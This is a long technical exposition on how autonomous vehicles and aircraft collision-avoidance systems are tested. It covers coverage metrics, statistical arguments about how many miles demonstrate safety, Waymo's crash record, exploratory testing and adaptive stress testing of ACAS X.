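Many developers measure coverage by counting scenarios, such as "the car ahead brakes and ours stops behind it". Hawkins and Alexander object that a team usually explores a fairly small set of scenarios, each a fixed sequence of events, and that much of the interesting behaviour begins only after the machine departs from that sequence.

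In a 2015 paper, Alexander and colleagues proposed situation coverage as an alternative. A situation is a starting position plus rules for how everyone in it moves, and what happens next depends partly on the machine being tested. Testers group the possible situations into categories and count how many categories they have tested.

In their example, roads can leave a junction only to the north, south, east or west, which gives fifteen possible shapes, counting dead ends. The car under test also has to meet four kinds of road user: a car, a bicycle, a heavy lorry and a pedestrian. Requiring each shape and each road user at least once would give nineteen items to cover, while requiring every road user at every shape would give sixty.

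A team could fill all sixty boxes and still miss a fault in one of them. For example, a car that ignores the length of other vehicles could try to turn just as a lorry turns across the same junction, and the lorry's rear wheels would swing into its path. The fault appears only if the two approach from particular directions at particular moments, and the boxes don't specify directions or timing. Every such scheme assumes that if the machine fails in one situation in a box, it fails in every situation in that box. Alexander and colleagues accept that a coverage measure is worth little without some reason to believe this.

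Hawkins and Alexander later tried the idea on a simulated car after planting seven faults in its software. They divided road maps into 216 boxes according to three distances, such as how far the car started from its target. One program generated maps at random and ran only those that filled a new box, while the other ran every map it generated. Both had the same amount of computing time.

| | Aiming for new boxes | Random |
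|---|---|---|
| Boxes filled | About 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | About 27% | About 20% |
| Faults revealed by an average map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Doubling the coverage made little difference. In a further experiment, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed faults. The researchers suspect that the planted faults were too easy to find. They had to choose easy ones because the car's own faults caused some kind of accident in about a third of runs even with nothing planted. The two faults hardest to find by random testing occurred only during overtaking, and there the guided method did better by 16 percentage points. The guided method may be more useful on mature software, as the researchers conclude, but the experiment doesn't show that.

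### Combining twelve factors

Two factors produced sixty boxes. Suppose engineers describe a street scene with twelve factors, including weather, light, road surface and type of road user, and give each factor five values. That makes 5¹², or 244,140,625, combinations. Simulating them one after another, at ten seconds each, would take about 77 years.

A common shortcut is pairwise testing, in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Twelve factors form 66 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,650 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of them, so a well-chosen set needs only a few dozen tests, and running fifty would take a little over eight minutes.

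Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it is not designed to cover failures that require three or more particular values together. Fifty tests can include at most 40% of the possible combinations of three values (11,000 of 27,500) and at most 8% of the combinations of four. The turning lorry failure depends on four values (the junction, the type of vehicle and both directions of approach), so a pairwise set would probably miss it.

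The tests also can't find failures that depend on the order of events. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) objects that combinatorial methods don't account for AI's use of statistical inference. A network that recognises one pedestrian in the rain may still miss the next, even though both count as the same test case.

Pairwise testing is useful for a team that would otherwise choose fifty scenes by hand, since people tend to choose scenes they have already thought about. But its results don't indicate how often the system will fail on the road, because it gives rare and common combinations much the same weight.

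### Whether passing a hard test covers the easier ones

Engineers often reduce the number of tests by concentrating on the hardest. They assume, for example, that a car that can stop from 80 km/h can also stop from 60. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption often fails in the eight openly available autopilots they examined.

They looked for tests that are as hard as possible but still fair. In a typical one, the car must cross a road on which it has to give way. Another vehicle is approaching at the speed limit, and a third stands still beyond the crossing. The car can wait, or it can go if two conditions hold:

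- It can reach the crossing before the approaching vehicle does.
- It can then stop behind the stationary one.

The car's acceleration and braking determine the smallest gaps in which it can safely go. For example, if it needs two seconds to reach the crossing and the speed limit is 50 km/h, the approaching vehicle must be at least 28 metres away. No autopilot could go safely in a smaller gap, so a test that required it to go would be unfair. If the gap is very large, the car could cross without changing speed, so a pass wouldn't show that it had noticed the other vehicle. The most informative tests use gaps just above the smallest safe ones.

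General conclusions from such tests depend on the autopilot having two properties. Li and colleagues call an autopilot "rational" if passing a hard test means it will pass easier ones, and "determinate" if passing from the start of a manoeuvre means it will also pass from any point along the way.

Five of the eight autopilots were not rational. LMDrive, for example, merged safely in front of a vehicle 35 metres away, but stopped and waited when the researchers added another vehicle behind that one. That was only overcautious, but all five sometimes crashed or broke a safety rule in an easier test after passing a harder one. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the types of scenario where it occurred.

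None of the eight was determinate when accelerating. The Carla autopilot started at 5 metres per second, 11 metres before a crossing, sped up and got through safely. When the researchers started it again from a point it had passed on that run, at the same speed and with the other vehicle in the same place, it accelerated less and was hit.

Seven of the eight were also inconsistent when braking. The Apollo autopilot needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than it needed from that same speed after it had begun braking at 30. A car travelling at 27.5 metres per second covers 26 metres in just under a second, so a delay before the brakes take effect might explain much of the difference. But a tester would still be wrong to infer one stopping distance from the other.

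Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't obtain strong enough guarantees unless they design autopilots to be rational and determinate. These results come from simulations of simple conflicts, and commercial systems may behave more consistently. The conclusion is also too broad, because it applies only when testers infer how a system will handle other cases from how it handles the hardest ones. A team can instead estimate a failure rate from a large random sample of ordinary driving, which requires neither property. The US braking rule also has a partial safeguard, because testers may choose any speed in the range, so a maker can't prepare for the top speed alone.

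### Signs that a coverage figure misleads

A coverage percentage can be high because few situations were listed for testing. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, tested a simulated drone that inspects mines. Their description of the mine included dust, moisture, airflow and methane, and it yielded thousands of combinations. For a first trial they kept five factors with two values each, including whether there was an obstacle and whether the mine was lit or completely dark, which made 32 situations. The trial was useful because it showed that in total darkness the drone turned a corner and then hit a bar. But testing all 32 situations would have given 100% coverage without including dust or dim light. Proma and colleagues are open about this, but a reader who saw only the percentage would not know.

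Measured coverage also depends on when a team counts a situation as tested. It could count "lorry at a T-junction" because the map contained both, even if the car never met the lorry there. Alexander and colleagues prefer to wait until the simulation has run and count the situation only if the car met the lorry at the junction. A similar problem arises when a car approaches a green light and can pass without changing speed, because it will do so whether or not it has seen the light.

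A large set of tests may contain many that are effectively the same. Li and colleagues describe a set of 330 simulated scenarios in which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the others varied only in objects that had no bearing on what the car should do. Successful tests can be just as repetitive. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) criticises manufacturers for citing the number of simulated miles, which doesn't show how many different roads, kinds of weather and traffic conditions those miles included.

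A coverage figure is least trustworthy when a computer generates tests only to raise it. The program can cover each category with the easiest case that qualifies, such as a lorry that the car meets at walking pace. Alexander and colleagues think coverage may be most valuable as a check on tests that people chose for other reasons, because an empty category then shows them something they forgot to try.

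## Calculating how much operation would demonstrate safety

To estimate how often an autonomous system will kill someone, a team has to run it in conditions like those of real use and count the failures. Testing every category in a coverage scheme doesn't provide that rate. When failures are as rare as road deaths or airliner crashes, the running time needed is enormous. Engineers have proposed several ways to shorten it, but each works only under assumptions that are hard to check.

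### The basic calculation

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of causing a death in every mile it drives. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e⁻ᵖⁿ. Testers who want to rule out a death rate of p with confidence C need a distance so long that a car that dangerous would have only a 1 − C chance of finishing it cleanly. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ equal to 1 − C gives the distance:

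n = −ln(1 − C) / p

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so testers can divide three by the rate they want to rule out.

In 2013, human driving in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Demonstrating that autonomous cars are at least as safe would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the 275-million-mile figure in 2016, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use it as their point of comparison in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. For an airliner's critical systems, the usual limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Demonstrating that takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

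A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. One that is twice as safe has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If testers allow for some deaths, they need to drive much further. In RAND's analysis, it takes about 5 billion miles to distinguish a car 20% safer than human drivers from one that is no safer, and the safer car would kill about 43 people over that distance.

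The formula also requires the test miles to resemble ordinary use. An exploratory tester who spends a week trying to make the car fail at one difficult junction may find something important, but can't count those miles toward the total.

A confidence of 95% here means that a car with the unacceptable rate would do this well only 5% of the time, not that the car is 95% likely to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to calculate how likely the system is to keep working. They show that, for an observer who starts with no opinion, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of observation without a failure.

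The strict airliner limit seems justified. Littlewood and Strigini point out that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the limit would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### Why debugging and backup software don't shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the shortcuts that engineers hoped to use. Its example is a flight computer that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, one such computer would run for 1.14 million years before it failed, and ten thousand running at the same time would take 114 years to produce one failure.

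Feeding inputs to a flight computer faster than they arrive in flight would usually save little time, because the computer already handles about ten or more inputs a second and has little speed to spare. The method works for a system that receives one input a day, which would take 1.3 years to test if each input took a tenth of a second.

A more promising method, which uses the trend in debugging, can still require an impractical amount of testing. Each time a program fails, programmers remove the fault, and a reliability-growth model extends the trend to predict how reliable the program has become. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running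 to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in tests of a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, the program had run for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th, 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

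Engineers also hoped to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version gets one input in a million wrong, and the mistakes are independent, two versions will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours. Testers would only have to measure how often each version fails.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than this assumption predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Ariane 5's two navigation computers were an extreme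 case because they were identical.

Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing the whole system, because that rate has to be as low as the system's limit. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed the versions failed independently would think the system more than 300 times as reliable as it was. Extra versions can still be worth having, and the experiments found some improvement, but testing can't establish that they bring the failure rate down to 10⁻⁹.

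Butler and Finelli saw two options, lowering the requirement or giving up on demonstrating it by experiment, and liked neither. British nuclear guidelines are an example of the first. Under them, according to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to make up the difference. Aviation's software standard is an example of the second, and it set no numerical failure rate for software.

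### What a repair does to the evidence

The calculations so far assume that the system stays the same. But a developer who finds a dangerous fault has to repair it, and a repaired system is strictly a new one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the danger. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

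Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that starting the whole test again after each repair can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the developers may have left other faults, and starting again discards that evidence. They proposed stopping rules that take the earlier failure into account when setting how long the test must continue.

A simple version of this idea gives the repair no credit and counts the failure against the new software. To rule out the human death rate with 95% confidence, a car would then need these distances:

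| Deaths so far | Number to divide by the rate | Total miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

Suppose a car kills someone after 10 million miles, and its maker repairs the fault and restarts the test, which takes 275 million miles. The total is then 285 million miles, 150 million short of the 435 million needed. If the death comes after 250 million miles, restarting the test brings the total to 525 million, which is more than enough. Even a total that large is enough only if the repair did no harm.

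### A thousand rare hazards

How much a repair helps depends on how many separate hazards make up the total risk. Koopman illustrates this with two cars that each fail dangerously about once in a million miles. The first has a single hazard with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per mile, so one repair makes it safe. The second has a thousand hazards, each with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per mile, so each repair removes only 0.1% of the risk. He calls this collection of rare hazards a "heavy tail".

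Suppose one car keeps failing for the same reason and another fails for a new reason each time. Testers can't tell which car they have after one failure, but they probably can after ten. A record of causes can therefore be more useful than a count of failures.

If the second car drives 100 million miles and its makers perfectly repair each fault as it appears, they will remove about 95 hazards, but more than 90% of the risk will remain. Removing 99% of the risk would take about 4.6 billion miles. Road testing is therefore a very slow way to find the hazards in a heavy tail, so developers have good reason to search for them in simulation.

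The example assumes that every hazard needs its own repair, which may be too pessimistic. Cruise's crash was extremely rare, but the rule that would have prevented the dragging would also protect a fallen cyclist or a child under the bumper. Nobody knows how many rare hazards on real streets share a repair.

### Starting with some confidence

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Zhao and colleagues include some of this knowledge by using conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, and revise it as results come in. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, so here they need to justify only one modest statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as human drivers". The method then uses whichever prior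 fits that statement and gives the least favourable result.

| Starting belief that the car is 100 times as safe | Miles without a death to show it is at least as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 90% confident | 69 million |
| RAND's method, with no starting belief | 275 million |
| 10% confident | 476 million |

Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the goal of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1. The very safe car is almost certain to drive 69 million miles without a death. In the worst case, the alternative is a car as dangerous as human drivers, which has a 47% chance of doing the same. A clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely for the very safe car, which is just enough to reach 95%. An engineer who starts with 10% confidence has to improve the odds by a factor of 171.

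Most of the confidence in the 69-million-mile result therefore comes from the starting belief, which is very hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company that relies on its past record. If n earlier projects all met their target, and the company started with no opinion about its methods, it should give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. To reach 90%, the company would need eight earlier cars, each known to be 100 times as safe as human drivers.

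Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and has no learned components, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. That would help, but even simple manoeuvres can have specification gaps, as happened when the Cruise taxi pulled over. Zhao and colleagues say that supporting beliefs strong enough for cars is an unsolved problem.

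The required mileage is also very sensitive to deaths. By the same formula, a single death raises it from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the least favourable prior, a good car would now kill about once in 10¹⁵ miles, so one death is strong evidence that the car is not good.

The approach is more practical where the stakes are lower. For a robot that inspects an offshore rig, an operator might want to show that it fails less than once per 1,000 miles. If the operator is already 90% confident that the robot is ten times better than that, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 by the basic formula.

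### Testing dangerous moments more often

Most driving is uneventful, so a simulator that copies it faithfully spends nearly all its time on uneventful trips. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then adjusts the crash estimate to correct for this. Suppose a pedestrian steps out without looking on one real trip in 10,000, and the simulator makes this happen on every second trip. That is 5,000 times too often, so each crash that results counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 10,000 simulated trips produce ten such crashes, the estimate is one crash in 5 million real trips. An ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce ten.

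Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a sophisticated form of this in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when they mattered most, and corrected the results for how often real drivers make them. They ran a real automated car on test tracks among this simulated traffic. Their method measured the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have.

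A speed-up of that size would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to somewhere between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how often each event happens on real roads. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the engineers think, the real crash rate from this cause is ten times the estimate. An event that the simulator can't produce, such as a pedestrian falling from another car's bonnet, adds nothing to the estimate. Importance sampling therefore gives good estimates for hazards that engineers have modelled, but the heavy tail consists largely of hazards that they haven't. A related technique, adaptive stress testing, also steers a simulator towards failures, but it is designed to find likely ones rather than to estimate an overall rate.

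### Waymo's mileage and its record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas, nearly the 275 million that seemed out of reach for any test programme in 2016. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers over the same distance. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it gives.

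| Most serious result of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Luck can't explain these differences. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends only to about nine, less than a sixth of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. Ruling out luck is easier than making a fair comparison with human drivers.

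Waymo takes its own crash data from reports that federal regulators require, and counts crashes regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to police. Without that adjustment, which critics could reasonably distrust, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

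Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects the main objections. Koopman notes that about half of Waymo's miles in California are without passengers, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. This matters for injuries inside the taxi, but it can't explain why Waymo has 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, or why its airbags deploy less often, since they deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The engineer Missy Cummings asks how much remote staff contribute to safety. That matters to anyone who wants to credit the software alone, but passengers and pedestrians benefit from the remote staff too.

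Liu, who co-wrote the importance-sampling study, objects that Waymo decides what to release and that its taxis mostly use streets with limits of 35 mph or less. He wants experiments in which researchers control the conditions. Waymo replies that it publishes its crash and location data. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), the company updated its site in June 2025 to focus on the most severe outcomes. These matter most, but readers may be suspicious of a company that chooses its headline measure after seeing the data.

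Even a defence of the company, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, accepted that outside analysis would be more credible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body, has since published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

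The IIHS study still relies on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily, and the researchers had to judge which crashes to count. That choice can greatly affect the result. In San Francisco they found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there over a longer period. But two analyses with different methods agree closely on injuries overall, and the remaining objections seem unlikely to explain a difference of about 80%.

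Most of Waymo's crashes also appear to be other people's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that another vehicle had hit the taxi from behind in 48 of them.

All these comparisons are with the average across human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than the current mix of drivers would on the same streets. It doesn't show how the taxis compare with a sober, attentive driver, or how they would perform on freeways or in snow.

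### Software updates and deaths

Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad update could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. Waymo drives enough to do this for serious-injury crashes. Human drivers have about 0.21 of these crashes per million miles on the streets where Waymo operates, so about 14 million miles without one would show with 95% confidence that the new software's rate is lower. Between September 2025 and June 2026, the fleet drove about 16 million miles a month.

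It would take about 17 months of operation without a death to demonstrate safety on that measure, and the next major update would probably come before then. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical result on deaths, and it groups them with serious injuries.

The distance driven so far is very close to RAND's figure, but that figure applies only if nobody has been killed. According to Zipper, Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in roughly their first 127 million miles, although they weren't directly responsible for either. If both count, and each killed one person, the distance needed rises to 578 million miles. A developer could exclude crashes that were somebody else's fault, but would then have to exclude such crashes from human drivers' record too.

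Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divides Waymo's 127 million miles by the two deaths and concludes that its death rate was higher than the human average of one in about 80 million miles. Two deaths are far too few to support that conclusion. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 47% chance of two or more deaths over that distance. Two deaths are consistent with any rate from about a seventh of the human average to four and a half times it.

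His comparison is also unfair to Waymo. He counts a death in a crash between two human drivers against the miles driven by both cars, but a death in a crash between a human driver and a Waymo against Waymo's miles alone. One of Waymo's two fatal crashes involved seven cars.

Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that Waymo, which was then giving 50,000 rides a week, might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. The fleet has grown so much that this estimate is out of date. Koopman has more recently suggested that a clear comparison will be possible at about 2 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in about nine years at its recent pace, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

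Until then, the fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since fatal crashes usually begin like those that injure. But the proportion of serious crashes that are fatal could differ for robotaxis. Liu suspects that their passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a given crash more deadly.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but the reconstructions can't include deaths from mistakes that a human driver probably wouldn't make, such as the death that Cruise's taxi nearly caused.

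## Searching for failures that no requirement names

Ordinary driving reveals rare failures very slowly, so testers also search for them. A person can do this by trying out a robot and taking notes. A computer can do it by running thousands of simulated trips and altering the ones that came closest to a crash. Computers are better at finding the rare combinations of events that cause a known kind of harm, but a person is more likely to notice a kind that nobody had thought of.

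### An exploratory session

Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, credit Jonathan Bach with publishing, in 2000, the first method for managing exploratory testing. In his method, testers work in sessions, each with a time limit and a written aim, called a charter. They take notes during the session, and a test lead later reads the notes and discusses them with the tester.

For a delivery robot, the charter might be "find out what the robot does at curb ramps when somebody on wheels wants to get past". The tester pushes an empty wheelchair towards a ramp where the robot is waiting to cross, and the robot doesn't move. When the tester tries again from the side, the robot backs up a few inches and stops, still in the way. The tester finds this odd and spends the next half hour testing how the robot reverses, which the charter didn't mention.

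The notes record the software version, what the tester did, what the robot did, and anything the tester meant to try but didn't. After reading twenty sets of notes, a test lead may realise that nobody has tested the robot on the ramps after dark.

### Experiments with a text editor

In 2007, Juha Itkonen and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of exploratory testing and testing with prepared test cases. Students tested jEdit, a text editor that contained both its own faults and faults the researchers had planted. Each student tested one set of features with prepared test cases and explored a different set without any. Itkonen and Mäntylä later repeated the experiment without the time limit on testing.

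In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) used the same editor and faults but gave each tester only one of the two methods. Those who used test cases had to write them during the session.

| | 2007 experiment | Repeat of 2007 experiment | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students and 24 professionals |
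| Time for testing | 90 minutes per method | No fixed limit | 90 minutes |
| Time for writing test cases | Extra | Extra | Part of the 90 minutes |
| Defects found | No significant difference | No difference | 292 by exploring, 64 with test cases |
| False reports | More with test cases | More with test cases | No significant difference |

Preparation time most likely explains the different results. When students could write their test cases beforehand, they found about as many defects with either method. When writing the test cases counted toward the same 90 minutes, exploratory testers found an average of 8.3 defects and testers using test cases found 1.8.

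Counting the preparation is fair for software that a team will test once, but less fair for software that changes every month, because the team can reuse its test cases. None of the experiments compared the methods on later runs.

The explorers in the third experiment also found 30 defects that appeared only when three or more inputs were combined, while the other group found two. Pairwise testing isn't designed to find such defects, so being especially good at finding them would be a valuable strength. But the explorers found more defects of every difficulty, and with only two hard ones in the other group, chance could explain the difference in the proportion of each group's defects that were hard.

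Certifiers may worry that the results of exploratory testing depend on who does it. Professionals using this approach found a median of nine defects and students found six, but that difference could be due to chance.

Both groups in these experiments tested a text editor and used its user's guide to check what it should do. The experiments therefore compare two ways of choosing tests. They don't show whether explorers are also better at noticing failures that no document mentions, which matters more for an autonomous system on a sidewalk. Testers can also stop to think between tests of a text editor, but they can't safely step in front of a car at 80 km/h to see how it reacts. They need a simulator for that, and it can run far more tests than a person can think up.

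### Letting a computer choose the tests

In the simplest automated method, a program randomly varies the starting positions, speeds and weather, runs the simulation, and checks for a crash. This finds common failures quickly but seldom finds rare ones.

Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of damaged or unexpected inputs. A fuzzer for a drone's radio link might send thousands of copies of a valid message, each damaged differently, such as by flipping a few bits or cutting off the end. Many fuzzers also keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and damage it further to reach deeper into the program. Fuzzing is good at finding messages that crash or freeze the software. It is much less useful for judging how a car drives, because a car can hit a pedestrian while its software keeps running normally.

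Engineers can search for that sort of failure with a program that scores each simulated run by how close it came to one. For example, if a car misses a crossing pedestrian by three metres, the program might make her start half a second later. If the car then misses her by one metre, the program keeps that change and makes another. This method can find a collision in a few dozen runs that random variation might not find in a million, but it can also get stuck on one kind of scenario. If the car always brakes in time for pedestrians, the program may use all its runs narrowing a safe gap by centimetres and never try a cyclist.

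A program that searches for any collision may find an absurd one. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. To deal with this problem, Li and colleagues excluded tests that no autopilot could pass, whereas Lee and colleagues look for the failure most likely to happen.

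### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a program searches for disturbances that make the system under test fail. At each step of the simulation, it chooses a disturbance, which can be anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step. The system responds as it normally would. Engineers supply a probability model, p(x | s), of how likely disturbance x is when the simulation is in state s. They can build the model from recorded data or expert judgement.

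The program looks for the sequence of disturbances with the highest value of

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)

on condition that the final state, sₜ, is a failure. The product gives the likelihood of the whole sequence. To guide the program towards it, Lee and colleagues give it points:

- For each disturbance, it gets log p(x | s), which is higher for more ordinary disturbances.
- If the run ends in a failure, it gets a large fixed bonus.
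- If the run ends safely, it loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing.

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the likelihoods, so among all the runs that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. The bonus must be large enough that no safe run can outscore a failure. It is the same for every failure, so a scrape counts as much as a fatal crash.

As an example, imagine a drone flying 10 feet from a wall in gusts that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A single gust of 5σ would push the drone into the wall. Two gusts of 2σ in a row would do the same, because the second would arrive while the drone was still tilted from the first. On a bell curve, a gust of kσ scores −k²/2, leaving out a constant that is the same for every gust. With a bonus of 100 for a crash and one point off for each foot of clearance, the scores are:

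| First gust | Second gust | Score for likelihood | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | Misses by 10 feet | −10 |
| 2σ | None | −2 | Misses by 6 feet | −8 |
| 2σ | 2σ | −4 | Hits the wall | 96 |
| 5σ | None | −12.5 | Hits the wall | 87.5 |

The single 2σ gust scores better than calm air, so the program is more likely to build on it. The program reports the crash caused by the pair of gusts because their likelihood score is 8.5 higher than that of the single 5σ gust, which makes them e⁸·⁵, or about 4,900, times more likely. The pair is also more useful to know about, because engineers can probably fix a drone that is slow to level out, while few drones have to survive a 5σ gust.

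A real search may involve fifty steps with countless possible disturbances at each, far too many to try them all. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known for playing Go. The program builds a tree of the choices it has tried, and each run goes like this:

1. The program resets the simulator to the same starting position.
2. At each point it has reached before, it either repeats a disturbance it has tried there or picks a new one. A limit on new ones makes it return to old ones often enough to learn how good they are.
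3. At the first point it has never reached, it adds that point to the tree and finishes the run with random disturbances.
4. It adds up the points and updates the average for each choice along the way.
5. If the total is the highest so far, it saves the sequence. Then it starts again.

When it repeats an old disturbance in the second step, it picks the one with the highest value of

average points + c√(ln N / n)

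where N is how often it has been at this point and n is how often it chose this disturbance there. The second term is large for a disturbance it has rarely tried, so one disappointing run doesn't rule that disturbance out. Engineers set c higher to make the program explore more.

### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a computer that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software in compiled form, and the researchers couldn't read its internal state. They therefore controlled the disturbances indirectly, by choosing the seeds (starting numbers) for the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always replays the same encounter.

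The disturbances were the simulated pilots' manoeuvres other than the climbs and descents that the computer ordered. The pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The program searched from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found a near-collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft, it found near-collisions from 25 of 100. Lee and colleagues also ran random sampling on the two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time and found no near-collisions.

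In one near-collision, the computer instructed a pilot to climb. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The computer reversed its instruction too late.

With three aircraft, the program found cases in which the computers gave all three the same climb rate, so they drew closer together without separating vertically. The computers coordinate in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem, so the finding was less useful, but it is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

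In other, less realistic findings, some pilots steered hard against their instructions before obeying them, or suddenly dived or climbed towards an aircraft they were about to pass. Engineers could make the computer step in earlier to cover such cases, but this would cause more needless alerts.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X side by side with TCAS, the older system it was to replace, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Starting from 2,700 positions in each search, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. A car developer could similarly compare software before and after an update, and might catch a new fault long before the fleet had driven enough miles to reveal it.

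RTCA, which sets standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Lee and colleagues write that understanding the remaining risk of near-collisions was important for certification, so exploratory results played a part. But the figures for that risk came from ordinary simulated encounters. In one set of 75 million encounters, ACAS X had 17% fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

### Real flights and learned simulators

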